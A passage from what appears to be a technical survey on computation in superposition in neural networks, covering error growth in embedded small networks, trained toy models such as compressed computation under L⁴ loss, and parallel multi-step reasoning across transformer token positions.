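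This second kind of error first appears in layer 2. The designer can place the inputs so that the first layer computes each small network's values without interference from the others' weights, but each later layer's input is whatever the previous layer produced. Experiments with a single computing layer therefore do not measure the largest source of error.

Without suppression, each layer would multiply this noise by about √(Td/D). With D = 4,096, d = 16 and T = 4,096, the factor is 4, so an error of 0.01 would grow to 2.56 in four layers. The construction therefore requires every small network to output exactly 0 when its input is close to 0, which a negative bias before the ReLU can achieve. Neurons in the large network that serve only inactive small networks then stay off, and noise gets through only at the few neurons that active networks use.

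The first version of this construction, from 2024, correctly calculated the error within one layer but underestimated how it grows over several layers. It gave each small network a random subspace of the large network's residual stream, where the errors soon overwhelm the signal. The 2025 correction replaced the random subspaces with the limited overlaps described above and recalculated the errors. It kept the main conclusion that the number of small networks grows with the large network's parameter count and not merely with its neuron count, but the new limit falls with z² rather than z.

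### How many networks fit

An active network adds a squared error of about d/D to the reading of any other network. With z networks active, each inactive network has a squared error of about zd/D. In the next layer, up to T of these errors feed back into the active networks, each scaled down by another factor of d/D. Each active network therefore gains a squared error of about zTd²/D² per layer from layer 2 onwards. This error must stay well below 1, so T can be at most on the order of D²/(d²z).

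Requiring that no network fail on any permitted input introduces another factor of z. There are roughly T^z ways to choose which networks are active, and the largest of N random errors exceeds the typical one by a factor of about √(2 log N). For N ≈ T^z, this factor is about √(2z log T), so T is at most of order D²/(d²z²), up to log factors.

Suppose the large network has 4,096 neurons per layer and each small one has 16. With separate neurons, 256 small networks fit. Dropping constants and logs, the formula gives these figures:

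| Active at once (z) | Networks stored | Ratio to 256 separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65,536 | 256 |
| 2 | 16,384 | 64 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 16 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 4 |
| 16 | 256 | 1 |

The advantage disappears when z reaches √(D/d), which is 16 here.

The constants and logs make a large difference at this size. Including just the log T factor reduces the 4,096 networks for z = 4 to about 630. With all 4,096, the squared error on an active network would grow by about 1/4 per layer and match a signal of size 1 by layer 5. There would also be enough neurons for at most four copies of each small neuron, so an inactive network that collided with all four active ones could have every copy spoiled.

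The formula can also be expressed in terms of parameter counts. In each layer, the 4,096 small networks have about a million weights in total, and the large network has 16.8 million, which is z² times as many. If the small networks are arbitrary and all weights have the same precision, the counting argument behind Adler and Shavit's parameter bound shows that no embedding could store many more weights than the large network has.

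For parallel traces, we need to distinguish T, the number of computations stored, from z, the number that run on a given input. A network with separate neurons can run all 256 of its small networks at once, whereas the embedded version with T = 4,096 can run only four. Superposition here lets a network store more computations but run fewer of them at once.

### Five rotations in a row

This embedding was tested with hand-set weights. The test put 557 small networks of width 4 into a large one of width 1,000, which could hold only 250 if they shared no neurons. Each neuron of a small network had six copies in the large one. Each small network rotated a point in the plane five times in succession by a fixed angle, chosen at random for each network.

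A plain rotation doesn't meet the noise requirement, because it turns a small false input into an equally small false output. Each network therefore also carries an "active" indicator α, which is 1 if the network should run and 0 if not. If r is a coordinate of the rotated point, the network computes the new coordinate as

ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α.

When α = 1, this is ReLU(r + 1) − 1, which equals r because a point at distance 1 from the origin has no coordinate below −1. When α = 0, it is ReLU(r − 1), which is 0 unless the noise in r exceeds 1. The indicator α therefore lets the rotation through or blocks it.

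The indicator must itself withstand noise, so every layer replaces it with

ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5).

This is 0 for any α up to 0.25 and 1 for any α of at least 0.75, so an indicator that has drifted to 0.9 returns to 1, and one at 0.1 returns to 0. The correction uses two of the small network's four neurons but, unlike the correction layers of Hänni and colleagues, adds no depth.

Without interference, a network that rotates by 90 degrees and starts at (1, 0) produces the trace (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1), (1, 0), (0, 1), a sequence of five results in which each is computed from the one before. If a second network is active, the same 1,000 neurons also compute its trace. Nothing removes errors from the points themselves, because every angle is valid and a slightly wrong point looks like a correct point at another angle. Rounding would remove these errors only if the networks were restricted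 to a fixed set of angles.

Always guessing the origin would give an error of 1. The average active network stayed below this for the first four rotations when one network was active, and for the first three when two or three were active. The worst of the 557 networks stayed below it for the first two rotations with one active, and for only the first with two active. With three active, the worst network's error was at least 1 on the first rotation.

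The errors also grew faster than the designers' formula predicted. For a single active network, the formula gives a mean squared error of about 0.03 at the fifth rotation, but the measured error was as large as guessing would give. The formula assumes that noise never switches on a neuron that should be off. In the test, noise pushed the indicators of inactive networks past 0.25. This switched on more neurons, which let through more noise.

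The embedding behaved as calculated only while T(d/D)² stayed below about 0.004. At this width, that means 250 networks, the same number that fit in separate neurons. If the same threshold held for D = 4,096 and d = 16, about 262 networks would fit, compared with 256 in separate neurons and the 4,096 in the table. The gain would become substantial only in much wider networks. With D/d = 2,500, for example, ten times as many networks would fit as in separate neurons.

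The designers wanted to test a method that suits many kinds of small network, so they avoided some shortcuts. A method built for this one task could copy the indicators from layer to layer instead of recalculating them, and the designers expect that dedicated correction layers would keep the networks stable for longer. They still had to change the general method, because the rotation networks had many weights in common, which broke an assumption that the weights of different networks are uncorrelated. To fix this, they embedded the average weights separately.

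### What the constructions leave out

In the rotation test, the input specifies which networks are active, and this set never changes. A language model would have to use its own noisy layers to work out from the context which computations it needs. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse, and their proofs cover only Boolean features.

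The capacity formula also assumes that the small networks are independent. In an image classifier, one detector for dogs facing left and another for dogs facing right can both feed a detector for dogs in any orientation. The same embedding can in principle handle such a chain, with later small networks taking the outputs of earlier ones as inputs, but the formula may not hold once networks interact. Related computations can also share parts. For example, a model could use one set of neurons for everything that leads to "Paris", including the location of the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France. A model may therefore be able to do many more things than it has independent networks.

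Sharing could also extend across layers. In the corrected construction, each layer of a small network runs in the same-numbered layer of the large one, but this isn't necessary in general. One step of a small computation could be spread over neurons and attention heads in several layers, with other computations using the same components. This is only a proposal so far, and the error calculations above don't cover it. It would also make the parts of a trained network harder to identify, since a single layer might hold only a fragment of a step.

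The prediction that each small network uses only a small share of the large network's neurons may hold more widely, because any connection that passes signal also passes noise. In some preliminary training experiments, toy networks with one computing layer learned such sparse connections when their inputs contained added noise like that from earlier layers, but not without it. This fits the prediction, but the evidence is weak because the training objective did little to reward keeping different tasks separate.

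A network with sparse connections can still have many neurons active at a time. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, about 20% of the MLP neurons are, far more than in this construction. That rate alone doesn't rule out this kind of computation, because a pair of neurons can also suppress noise while both are on. If the pair computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the result stays at 1 for any x above 1.

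All the proofs and tests in this section concern MLPs. The corrected embedding omits the residual stream, although its designers think a modified version would work with one. In a transformer, the results apply most directly to the MLP layers at a single position. Attention is harder to analyse because its scores are products of queries and keys, both of which may contain interference. Softmax and the rescaling of activations between layers might reduce noise, but the embedding's designers have not studied either. Research on attention superposition in language models is at an early stage, and Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe their work on it in *Progress on Attention* as preliminary.

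Researchers do not know whether training produces anything like the correction layers. Hänni and colleagues point to experiments on GPT-2 small in which slight changes to an activation vector hardly affected the output, as would happen if later layers removed small errors, but they call this evidence weak. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reverse-engineers a small trained network but does not settle whether superposition still arises in networks with several layers, or whether error correction appears there.

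## Whether trained toy networks compute in superposition

In all the constructions above, a designer chose the weights. Gradient descent might never find such weights, or it might find better ones. Researchers have studied this in networks small enough to analyze in detail.

### The absolute-value networks of 2022

Elhage and colleagues trained the first examples in 2022. Their networks had to return the absolute value of each input number, or feature. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), one feature takes two neurons, and a network with three features and six neurons learned that arrangement. The main experiment had 100 features, most of them zero on any given input and the rest between −1 and 1, but only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features if none were shared.

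The loss was the squared error, weighted so that each feature counted 0.8 times as much as the one before it. When features were active often, each neuron represented one feature. When they were active rarely enough, features shared neurons, and the networks represented more features than they had neurons. The most important features still tended to have their own neurons. Since the first 20 features carry about 99% of the total weight, sharing occurred mainly among features whose errors added little to the loss.

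Some neurons followed a pattern that Elhage and colleagues call asymmetric superposition. For example, a neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, then writes to A's output with weight 1/2 and to B's with weight 2. If only B is on, at −1, the neuron outputs 1/2. B's output is then 1, which is correct, but A's is 1/4 when it should be 0. If only A is on, at 1, the neuron outputs 2. A's output is then 1, which is correct, but B's is 4 when it should be 0. A second neuron corrects this larger error by pushing B's output far below zero whenever A is positive, so that a ReLU on that output sets it to 0. B's output is therefore also 0 when both features are on, but sparse features are rarely on together.

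That final ReLU makes the task easier. Each of the 100 outputs has one, so the network can reduce interference in every feature separately, which a layer with fewer neurons than features cannot do. Elhage and colleagues also could not use the loss to measure how much sharing helped, because they increased sharing by making the features sparser, which changes the task.

Computation in superposition requires polysemantic neurons, as Adler and Shavit note, but their presence doesn't prove that a network computes this way. A convincing demonstration needs a comparison with the best network that gives each neuron a single function, on a target where a network can do well only by computing in superposition. It also needs to show that changing the shared neurons alters the outputs as the proposed mechanism predicts.

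### An advantage that came from the labels

In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model called compressed computation that seemed to win such a comparison. It has 100 sparse inputs and 50 ReLU neurons, and its target output for each input x is x + ReLU(x). A fixed random matrix writes the inputs into a 1,000-dimensional residual stream as nearly orthogonal directions. The stream carries x straight to the output, so the neurons only have to add ReLU(x).

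If no neuron is shared between functions, 50 neurons can compute 50 of the 100 functions perfectly and ignore the other 50. An ignored function has a mean squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had a lower loss than this on sparse inputs. It also treated all 100 features alike, with each output at roughly 70% of its correct value.

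In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026, first presented at a workshop in 2025), Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues traced the advantage to the residual stream. Because the directions overlap slightly, the stream adds a little of every other input to each output. To match the target, the neurons must therefore produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a fixed matrix that mixes the inputs. The design introduced the Mx term by accident.

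Bhagat and colleagues built an equivalent network with one hidden layer, trained it directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, and varied M. When M was zero, the network no longer beat 0.083 on sparse inputs. Replacing the original M with random matrices restored the advantage, which grew with the size of their entries up to a standard deviation of about 0.03.

Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the mixing term M had only helped training find a good solution. They took a network trained with M and continued its training without M. The loss returned to the 0.083 baseline at once, so the advantage depended on M being in the target.

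The weights also reflected the structure of M. The neurons' read and write directions lay mostly in the space spanned by the top 50 eigenvectors of M, those with the most positive eigenvalues. The network passed on roughly 50 directions and strongly suppressed the rest.

A simplified calculation, which Bhagat and colleagues do not make, suggests why this lowers the loss. Suppose one input is active and the neurons respond only if it is positive. The correct output is then x + Mx, but 50 neurons can cover only 50 of its 100 dimensions. Without M, all dimensions matter equally, so the network misses half of the total output. Adding M makes some dimensions matter less, and the network can leave those out. But M also adds to the loss, because the network misses the term Mx for negative inputs. The reduction in loss grows in proportion to the size of M's entries, while the added loss grows with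 their square. For a symmetric random M, the loss is lowest when the entries have a standard deviation of about 0.028, in line with the measured limit.

The refutation has gaps. The figure of 0.083 is the right baseline only when M is zero, and Bhagat and colleagues did not calculate the baseline for other values of M. They also built weights by hand from M alone, using a method that splits a matrix into two factors, one of which has no negative entries. These weights had a loss below 0.083 and reproduced the dependence on M's size, but their loss was still higher than the trained network's.

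### The same task under L⁴ loss

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim, who also worked on the refutation, removed the model's residual connection, so that the target is ReLU(x) alone. They gave each of the 100 inputs a 2% chance of being active. Under the usual L² loss, the mean squared error, the 50 neurons still learned half of the functions and ignored the rest. Under L⁴ loss, the mean fourth power of the error, they learned all 100 about equally well. Losses with five different exponents, from 2.5 to 8, all gave this kind of solution.

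An example with three features in two dimensions shows why the exponent matters. Suppose exactly one feature is active, at strength 1. A network can give two features a dimension each and drop the third. It is then off by 1 on a third of inputs and exact on the others. It can instead represent the features as three directions 120 degrees apart and scale the readouts by 2/3. The active feature then reads 2/3 and each of the others reads −1/3, so every output is off by 1/3 on every input.

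| Code | Average total squared error | Average total fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|
| Two features kept, one dropped | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All three at 120 degrees | 1/3 | 1/27 |

Squared error therefore gives no reason to prefer either code, while the fourth power strongly favours spreading the error. Linda and Phil worked through this case and a few others in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. They suspect that with one active feature, all codes that use every dimension have the same squared error. Linear algebra confirms this, because for T features in D dimensions, the best linear readout of any such code leaves a total squared error of T − D, summed over the T possible inputs.

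The same limit applies to the 50-neuron network when a single positive input is active, because all its outputs lie in one 50-dimensional space. Averaged over the features, its squared error can't be lower than that of a network that ignores half of the functions. (The 2022 networks also minimised squared error, but the ReLU on each output could remove negative interference, so sharing could still pay.)

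The L⁴ result therefore shows that the network can spread an unavoidable error across its outputs so that all 100 functions remain usable, not that sharing reduces the total squared error. For an input of strength 1, spreading the minimum total squared error of 0.5 evenly leaves an error of about 0.07 on each output. Whether this counts as computing 100 functions depends on whether a later step can tolerate small errors on every output.

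### Codewords over neurons

In the L⁴ network, each feature has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that fire when the feature is positive. The feature's weights to these neurons average 0.34, and its weights to all others are about −0.02. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output layer is close to a scaled copy of the input layer's pseudoinverse, the linear map that best undoes the input layer.

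Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this description by taking the activations that one feature produces and placing them on the neurons of another feature's codeword. The largest output then belonged to the second feature for every pair with codewords of equal length. So the set of active neurons identifies the feature, whatever their exact activations.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also rebuilt the network from the codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for all others, and a scale for the output layer. Its L⁴ loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. Codewords designed by hand did about as well, at 1.12 times, provided that each had five neurons and the overlaps were small and even. Without the adjustment for overlaps, the same design had 1.67 times the trained loss. By comparison, ignoring half of the functions gives about 28 times the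 trained loss. Part of the remaining 12% gap comes from variation in the individual weights, which they only partly understand.

The outputs are consistently too low, at about 0.81 of the correct value when one feature is active. Lower outputs reduce the false signals on inactive features, as the negative bias does in the pentagon.

This network meets the standard set out above better than any earlier example, since the target contains no mixing term and the intervention had the predicted effect. It resembles the random subsets in the proofs by Hänni and colleagues, but those proofs concern Boolean ANDs, while this task has continuous values. However, the network has one hidden layer, so no later layer has to compute with its approximate outputs. A larger version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread its error evenly, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether it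 uses the same mechanism.

*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) found similar codes on a different task. The input was a short list of tokens at varying strengths, and the network had to give equal probability to every token on the list and none to any other. The loss was the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The trained network gave each token a random-looking set of neurons and evened out the activations of all neurons used by the listed tokens. A token then got the highest score if all its neurons were active.

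A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for checking membership of a list, works in the same way. It never misses a listed item, but it occasionally accepts an unlisted one whose set of bits happens to be covered by those of listed items. The network also made this kind of mistake, so its errors were rare but large. Gibson considers the explanation incomplete because it does not explain why the network's probabilities are so nearly equal.

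*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* confirms that the loss affects the code in 400 small networks with 50 to 400 neurons. After L² training, even the best linear readout had 19 to 32 times the minimum possible squared interference. After L⁴ training, the interference was within 0.1% of the minimum, but an untrained random code came within 2%, so low interference is not evidence that a network learned anything. Training modestly increased the number of features that can be active at once while a linear rule still separates every feature in the worst case. With 200 neurons, the limit was eight for a trained code and six for a random one. This relative advantage shrank as the networks grew wider.

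### A dense solution to the all-pairs AND task

The networks above compute a separate function of each input. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, the task in the construction by Hänni and colleagues. The network had 100 Boolean inputs, exactly three of them on at a time, and 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs. Each input and output had its own coordinate, so only the neurons were scarce.

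When three inputs are on, three pairs are true because both members are on, 291 have one member on, and 4,656 have neither. A network that always outputs zero would be right on all but the three true pairs. Newgas therefore used a root-mean-square error weighted so that the three kinds of pair contribute equally, and also penalized large weights.

The theoretical construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and gives the rest zero weight. In the trained network, each neuron gives every input either a positive weight or a negative one, each with a single fixed value, and the choice appears random. Representative values are 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the others.

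For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to the signs of the two weights. With those values and a bias of 0.05, a neuron in each group outputs the following when no other input is on:

| Inputs on | Both positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
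| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout adds the first and last groups, subtracts the middle two and multiplies by 4. The result is 0 in the first three rows and 1 in the last, as AND requires. The third active input shifts the neurons' outputs up or down, and averaging over each group removes most of that noise.

The dense network averages over all 1,000 neurons for every pair of inputs, whereas the sparse construction uses only the neurons that read both inputs. With s inputs on and d neurons, Newgas estimates that the variance of the readout scales as s²/d in the dense case and s/√d in the sparse case, ignoring log factors. Dense weights are therefore better when few inputs are on. The estimate relies on approximations that Newgas did not prove. The penalty on large weights also favours many small weights over a few large ones.

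At this size, the contrast in density may be smaller than it looks. The proof's formula for the fraction of inputs each neuron reads, log² m/√d for m inputs, gives 0.67 for 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons. The fraction becomes small only in much wider networks.

Training still produced the dense arrangement with 4,950 neurons, enough for each pair of inputs to have its own. It no longer did so reliably when ten or more inputs were active at once. Some networks then learned a simple sum, outputting 0.4 times the number of active inputs in the pair, while in others the first layer's weights stayed at their random starting values. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* also reports that the weights divide less neatly into two values when the number of active inputs varies between training examples.

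### Why a readable feature may be unused

Newgas also froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. The readout weights had a similar pattern, and training the first layer improved the loss only by a constant factor. This fits the earlier result that a random layer makes every pairwise AND readable. Newgas therefore offers another interpretation of the experiment, that sparse features stored in random directions already allow a linear readout of any Boolean function, with some error.

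In this experiment, the readout is part of the network and the training target includes every AND, so the network uses them. A probe on a language model, by contrast, is a readout that a researcher adds, so it can succeed even if no later layer uses the AND.

Testing whether the model uses the AND requires removing the signal for it, leaving the signals for the two single features intact, and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. This is difficult in a dense network because every neuron contributes to every pair. Shi and colleagues therefore place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence and require an intervention for claims near the top. They cite a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into features. Versions whose feature directions barely move from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained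 ones on several standard tests.

### Memorising name pairs

Training can also produce a solution that makes sharing unnecessary. In one toy task, a network receives a first name and a last name and must output 1 if together they name one of eight famous athletes, such as Babe Ruth or Peyton Manning. Each name has its own input coordinate.

A handcrafted solution uses six neurons. Each neuron reads the first and last names of four athletes and has a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 only if both input names are among those it reads. Every athlete activates three neurons, and the network accepts a pair of names if all three fire. The mismatched pair "Peyton Ruth" activates only two, because two neurons cover both athletes while the third covers Manning but not Ruth. The same code needs only 12 neurons for 64 athletes.

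A trained network with six neurons only partly matched this design. A couple of its neurons raised the output for famous pairs, as expected, but others worked in twos, using subtraction to detect wrong combinations and lower the output for them. In a simple version of this method, "Babe" counts as +1 and "Ruth" as −1, "Peyton" as +2 and "Manning" as −2, and so on. The numbers for a real athlete cancel, but "Peyton Ruth" gives 2 − 1 = 1. Two neurons computing ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), where s is the sum, detect any nonzero sum. They can handle any number of athletes as long as no name appears in two pairs.

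The subtractive method uses two neurons to compute one number and check whether it is zero, rather than to compute eight separate ANDs. The method would fail if the network then had to name the athlete's sport, because every famous pair leaves both neurons at zero. The additive code activates a different set of neurons for each athlete, so a later layer could still tell them apart.

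## Parallel chains of reasoning across token positions

The toy networks and embeddings above use a single vector. A transformer updates one vector per token in every layer, so it can also run chains in parallel by giving each its own position. Chains at different positions share no coordinates, so they can't corrupt each other, and they interact only when an attention head copies something from one position to another. The number of chains therefore depends on the length of the input, not on how many directions fit into a vector.

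A model uses both methods together when chains merge. If one position takes over the results of another, its vector has to hold both sets of results, so packing and interference matter again. How quickly the model can finish a long chain depends partly on how much each position can take over at once.

### Doubling along a chain

Suppose a prompt contains eight facts that link nine items in a chain, 0→1, 1→2 and so on up to 7→8, and the task is to find where the chain from item 0 ends. For simplicity, assume that each item has one position and that every position can read every other. In the first layer, each position finds the fact about its own item and records the successor. In the second layer, each position looks up the position of the item it recorded and copies the successor stored there, which is the item two steps ahead of its own. Each later layer repeats this lookup.

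| After layer | Record at item 0 | Record at item 1 | Record at item 2 | Record at item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The last item points to itself, so records stop there. In general, L layers cover 2^(L−1) links, so 11 layers are enough for 1,000. A model that worked only at item 0 would need eight layers to follow the eight links. Four are enough here because the position for item 4 follows the second half of the chain while the position for item 0 follows the first. This takes more work in total, since nine positions make 36 lookups in four layers, while a single position would make eight.

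This kind of doubling doesn't require superposition. Each position stores only its own item and one record, regardless of the chain's length, so the width only has to be large enough to distinguish the items.

Models that generate text use a left-to-right mask, so the position for item 0 can't attend to item 4 if item 4 comes later in the prompt. How far such a model can follow a chain of facts therefore depends on their order.

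### Between doubling and tripling

In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out this dependence for prompts that list a chain's facts as token pairs, in any order, and end with a start item. They replace the transformer with a few rules. In the first layer, the second token of each pair copies the first. In every later layer, a position copies the contents of every earlier position that it shares a token with, and it never discards anything. Under these rules, the number of steps L layers can take from the start item is at least 2^(L−1) − 1 and at most (3^(L−1) − 1)/2.

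| Layers | Steps in any order | Steps in the best order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 5 | 15 | 40 |
| 6 | 31 | 121 |

The lower figures come from doubling, and they fall one short of a power of two because the start item comes without a fact and gains nothing in the first layer. The higher figures come from positions that extend their chains at both ends. The position holding 2→3 shares item 2 with the fact 1→2 and item 3 with the fact 3→4. If both facts appear earlier in the prompt, the position can copy both in one layer and then holds three links instead of two. In the next layer, it can add three more links at each end.

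A chain can grow at both ends only if the position storing it keeps its tokens distinct. A plain sum of the vectors for 2 and 3 is the same for 2→3 as for 3→2, so it would not show which token comes first. Attention avoids this by multiplying what it copies by a matrix before adding it, which puts the copied token in a different subspace from the token already there. Later heads can then match on either token. The faster rate therefore relies on both kinds of parallelism, processing many positions at once and storing several tokens in each.

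Under these rules, one position can hold up to 3^(l−1) + 1 different tokens after l layers, which is 10 after three layers and 244 after six. Tian and colleagues assume a hidden dimension large enough to keep these tokens in separate subspaces. Their bounds don't cover narrower models, where the subspaces would have to overlap and the tokens would interfere with each other.

Tian and colleagues also trained three-layer transformers. Under the rules, these can complete three steps whatever the order of the facts in the prompt, and four if the order is favourable. The models solved three-step problems perfectly, using test facts that never occurred in training. Accuracy fell to 46.1% on four steps and 25.1% on five. For four steps, the order is favourable when the third fact comes after both the second and the fourth, so that its position can collect both. The model was right on about 90% of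 these prompts and about 20% of the others. If all orders are equally likely, a third of the prompts are favourable, which would give an overall accuracy of about 43%, close to the measured 46.1%. This is fairly specific evidence for the mechanism, although it comes from one small model size.

Without the left-to-right restriction, the order of the input no longer matters. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer with one position per node of an undirected graph, where each position starts with a list of its node's neighbours. Suppose each position's list contains all nodes within r links. The lists of two positions up to 2r links apart then share a node. Attention can detect this overlap and add the second position's list to the first's, so the radius grows from r to 3r in one layer.

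An L-layer model can thus decide connectivity whenever connected nodes are at most 3^L links apart. Ye and colleagues prove that no choice of nonnegative weights does better on all graphs. This model also needs more width to achieve its speed, since each layer doubles the length of the vectors by appending its output in new coordinates instead of adding it to the old ones.

### Hops through a sequence

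*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies the k-hop task, which asks for the token reached after k hops. Each hop starts from a token, finds its most recent earlier occurrence and moves to the token right after that. Every hop points backwards, so reading left to right is no obstacle. In the string "baebcabebdea", the previous "a" before the final one is in sixth place and is followed by "b", so one hop gives "b". The previous "b" before that one is in fourth place and is followed by "c", so two hops give "c".

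Each hop depends on the one before, but all positions can find their first hop at the same time and then repeatedly double the number of hops they have followed. Sanford and colleagues construct a transformer that follows k hops in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, with one attention head per layer and a width that does not grow with k. A recurrent network reads the tokens one at a time and must store anything it may need later in a state of limited size, so it needs either k layers or a state whose width grows at least in proportion to N/k⁶ for N tokens.

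Transformers also learn the task. Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on strings of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet, mixing all values of k up to 16. Four layers were enough for k up to 4, five for k up to 8 and six for k up to 16, as the formula predicts. Many attention patterns matched the intermediate results of the construction, such as the position a token reaches after a given number of hops. This suggests that the models use doubling, though attention patterns are weaker evidence than an intervention would be.

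### Positions as machines

The same study connects transformers with massively parallel computation, a model in which many machines work on one large input. Each machine holds only a small part of the input. In every round, it can do any computation on the data in its memory and then exchange messages with other machines. The total it sends or receives in a round must fit into that memory. Researchers who design such algorithms mostly try to reduce the number of rounds.

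Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer with R + 1 layers can simulate R rounds. Each position acts as a machine, the position-wise parts of a layer do the local computation, and attention delivers the messages. A position that receives several messages in one layer gets only their average, so delivery again requires packing. The construction writes each message as several copies of an addressed packet in a sparse vector, so the receiver can still recover it if some copies collide with those of other messages. The random codes in Adler and Shavit's construction rely on similar redundancy.

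In this proof, the width needed to pack up to s messages per position grows as s⁴, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of messages therefore multiplies the width by 16, and ten messages give a factor of 10,000. This growth rate has not been proven necessary, and Sanford and colleagues would like to reduce it.

They also prove the converse, that massively parallel machines can simulate an L-layer transformer in a number of rounds proportional to L, if the total width of its heads is well below the input length N. One group of machines handles the tokens, another computes the attention score for every pair of tokens, and a third moves data between them. This simulation needs on the order of N² machines, whereas the first simulates only a near-linear number of machines with N positions, so the two models do not match exactly.

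The match is close enough to transfer a limit on depth. A standard conjecture says that machines of this kind need on the order of log N rounds to tell one cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2. If it holds, a transformer of limited width needs depth of order log k for the k-hop task, for suitable values of k, and doubling is the best possible strategy up to a constant factor. This leaves room for tripling, which changes only the base of the logarithm. (The circuit-complexity theorems on logarithmic depth use a different model of the transformer.)

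Sanford and colleagues let each position apply any function to its own vector, so the theorem counts only the rounds of communication between positions. It therefore needs a limit on width. If a vector could hold the whole input, depth would be unnecessary, because one layer could gather all the tokens at a single position, which would then compute the answer alone. Real MLPs can't compute arbitrary functions, so a wide vector would not be enough for them.

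Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove a trade-off of this kind between width and positions. The prompt lists the edges of a directed graph with N nodes and ends with a node that has exactly one outgoing edge. The model must output the node that edge leads to. The start and end of each edge are separate tokens. With a single layer, the last position has to receive enough information about all the edges, so the number of heads times the width times the bits of precision must be at least on the order of N² for dense graphs. With two layers, the position of each edge's end can first copy that edge's start, in parallel across all edges, and the last position then looks up the right one. The required product falls to the order of N log N, even for a full search with backtracking.

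### A tree search taken apart

Models trained on k-hop have the right scaling, but that isn't causal evidence that results computed at one position are used at another. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a transformer trained to find paths in trees. The prompt lists the edges of a 16-node binary tree in shuffled order, then the goal (always a leaf) and the root. The model must output the path from root to goal. It has six layers with one attention head each, 128-dimensional vectors and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the complete correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

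The hard part is the first step. At the root, the model has to choose a child that leads to the goal, which may be many edges away, and it can't write down any intermediate steps first. Searching from the goal is easier, because every node has only one parent. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model does this:

1. In layer 1, the end of each edge copies the start of that edge, and the last position copies the goal.
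2. In layer 2, the last position finds the edge that ends at the goal and copies its start, which is the goal's parent.
3. Each later layer can climb one more edge in the same way.

With six layers, the last position can climb five edges. Results from linear probes support the first step. Before layer 1, a probe at the end of an edge could hardly identify the edge, with an F1 score of 0.11 (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect). After layer 1, the score was 1.00.

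Brinkmann and colleagues tested the climb with causal scrubbing. If the head in layer 4 only writes the node three edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place. When they swapped the outputs of heads between such trees, the model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, this description of the climb still fitted the first four layers but failed for the last two.

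Those last two layers matter because the model handles longer paths by searching from several positions. Some tokens, such as the commas, carry nothing the task needs, and others hold information that the model has already copied elsewhere. The model uses these positions as working memory, and Brinkmann and colleagues call them register tokens. Each register receives another node of the tree and climbs from there while the last position climbs from the goal. Suppose a register has found the subpath A→E→B and the last position has found B→C→G, where G is the goal. Both subpaths contain B, so the last position can copy the register's subpath and move up two edges in one layer.

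A probe on the registers after layer 4 recovered the expected subpaths with an F1 score of 0.93. To test whether the model uses these subpaths, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the registers' contents with those from another tree. The replacement had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away and very little effect at five. At greater distances, it clearly reduced the model's preference for the correct next node.

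The registers therefore carry parallel traces in the strict sense. Each trace occupies its own vector while it runs, but that vector contains several nodes of the trace's subpath, and a merge puts two subpaths into one vector. Linear probes can recover these nodes, but they don't show whether the nodes' directions overlap, so the study neither confirms nor rules out feature superposition here.

The registers account for only part of the model's success on long paths. Its last two layers also identify the children of the current node and favour those that are not leaves. A long path in a tree of only 16 nodes leaves few nodes for side branches, so a child that is not a leaf is often the correct next step.

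The model also does not achieve full doubling. Tian and colleagues calculate that six layers allow at least 31 steps along a single chain, more than the 15 edges in the longest possible path through a 16-node tree. The trained model instead climbs one edge at a time, merges late and sometimes guesses. Because this already gives 99.7% accuracy, training provided little pressure towards a faster method.

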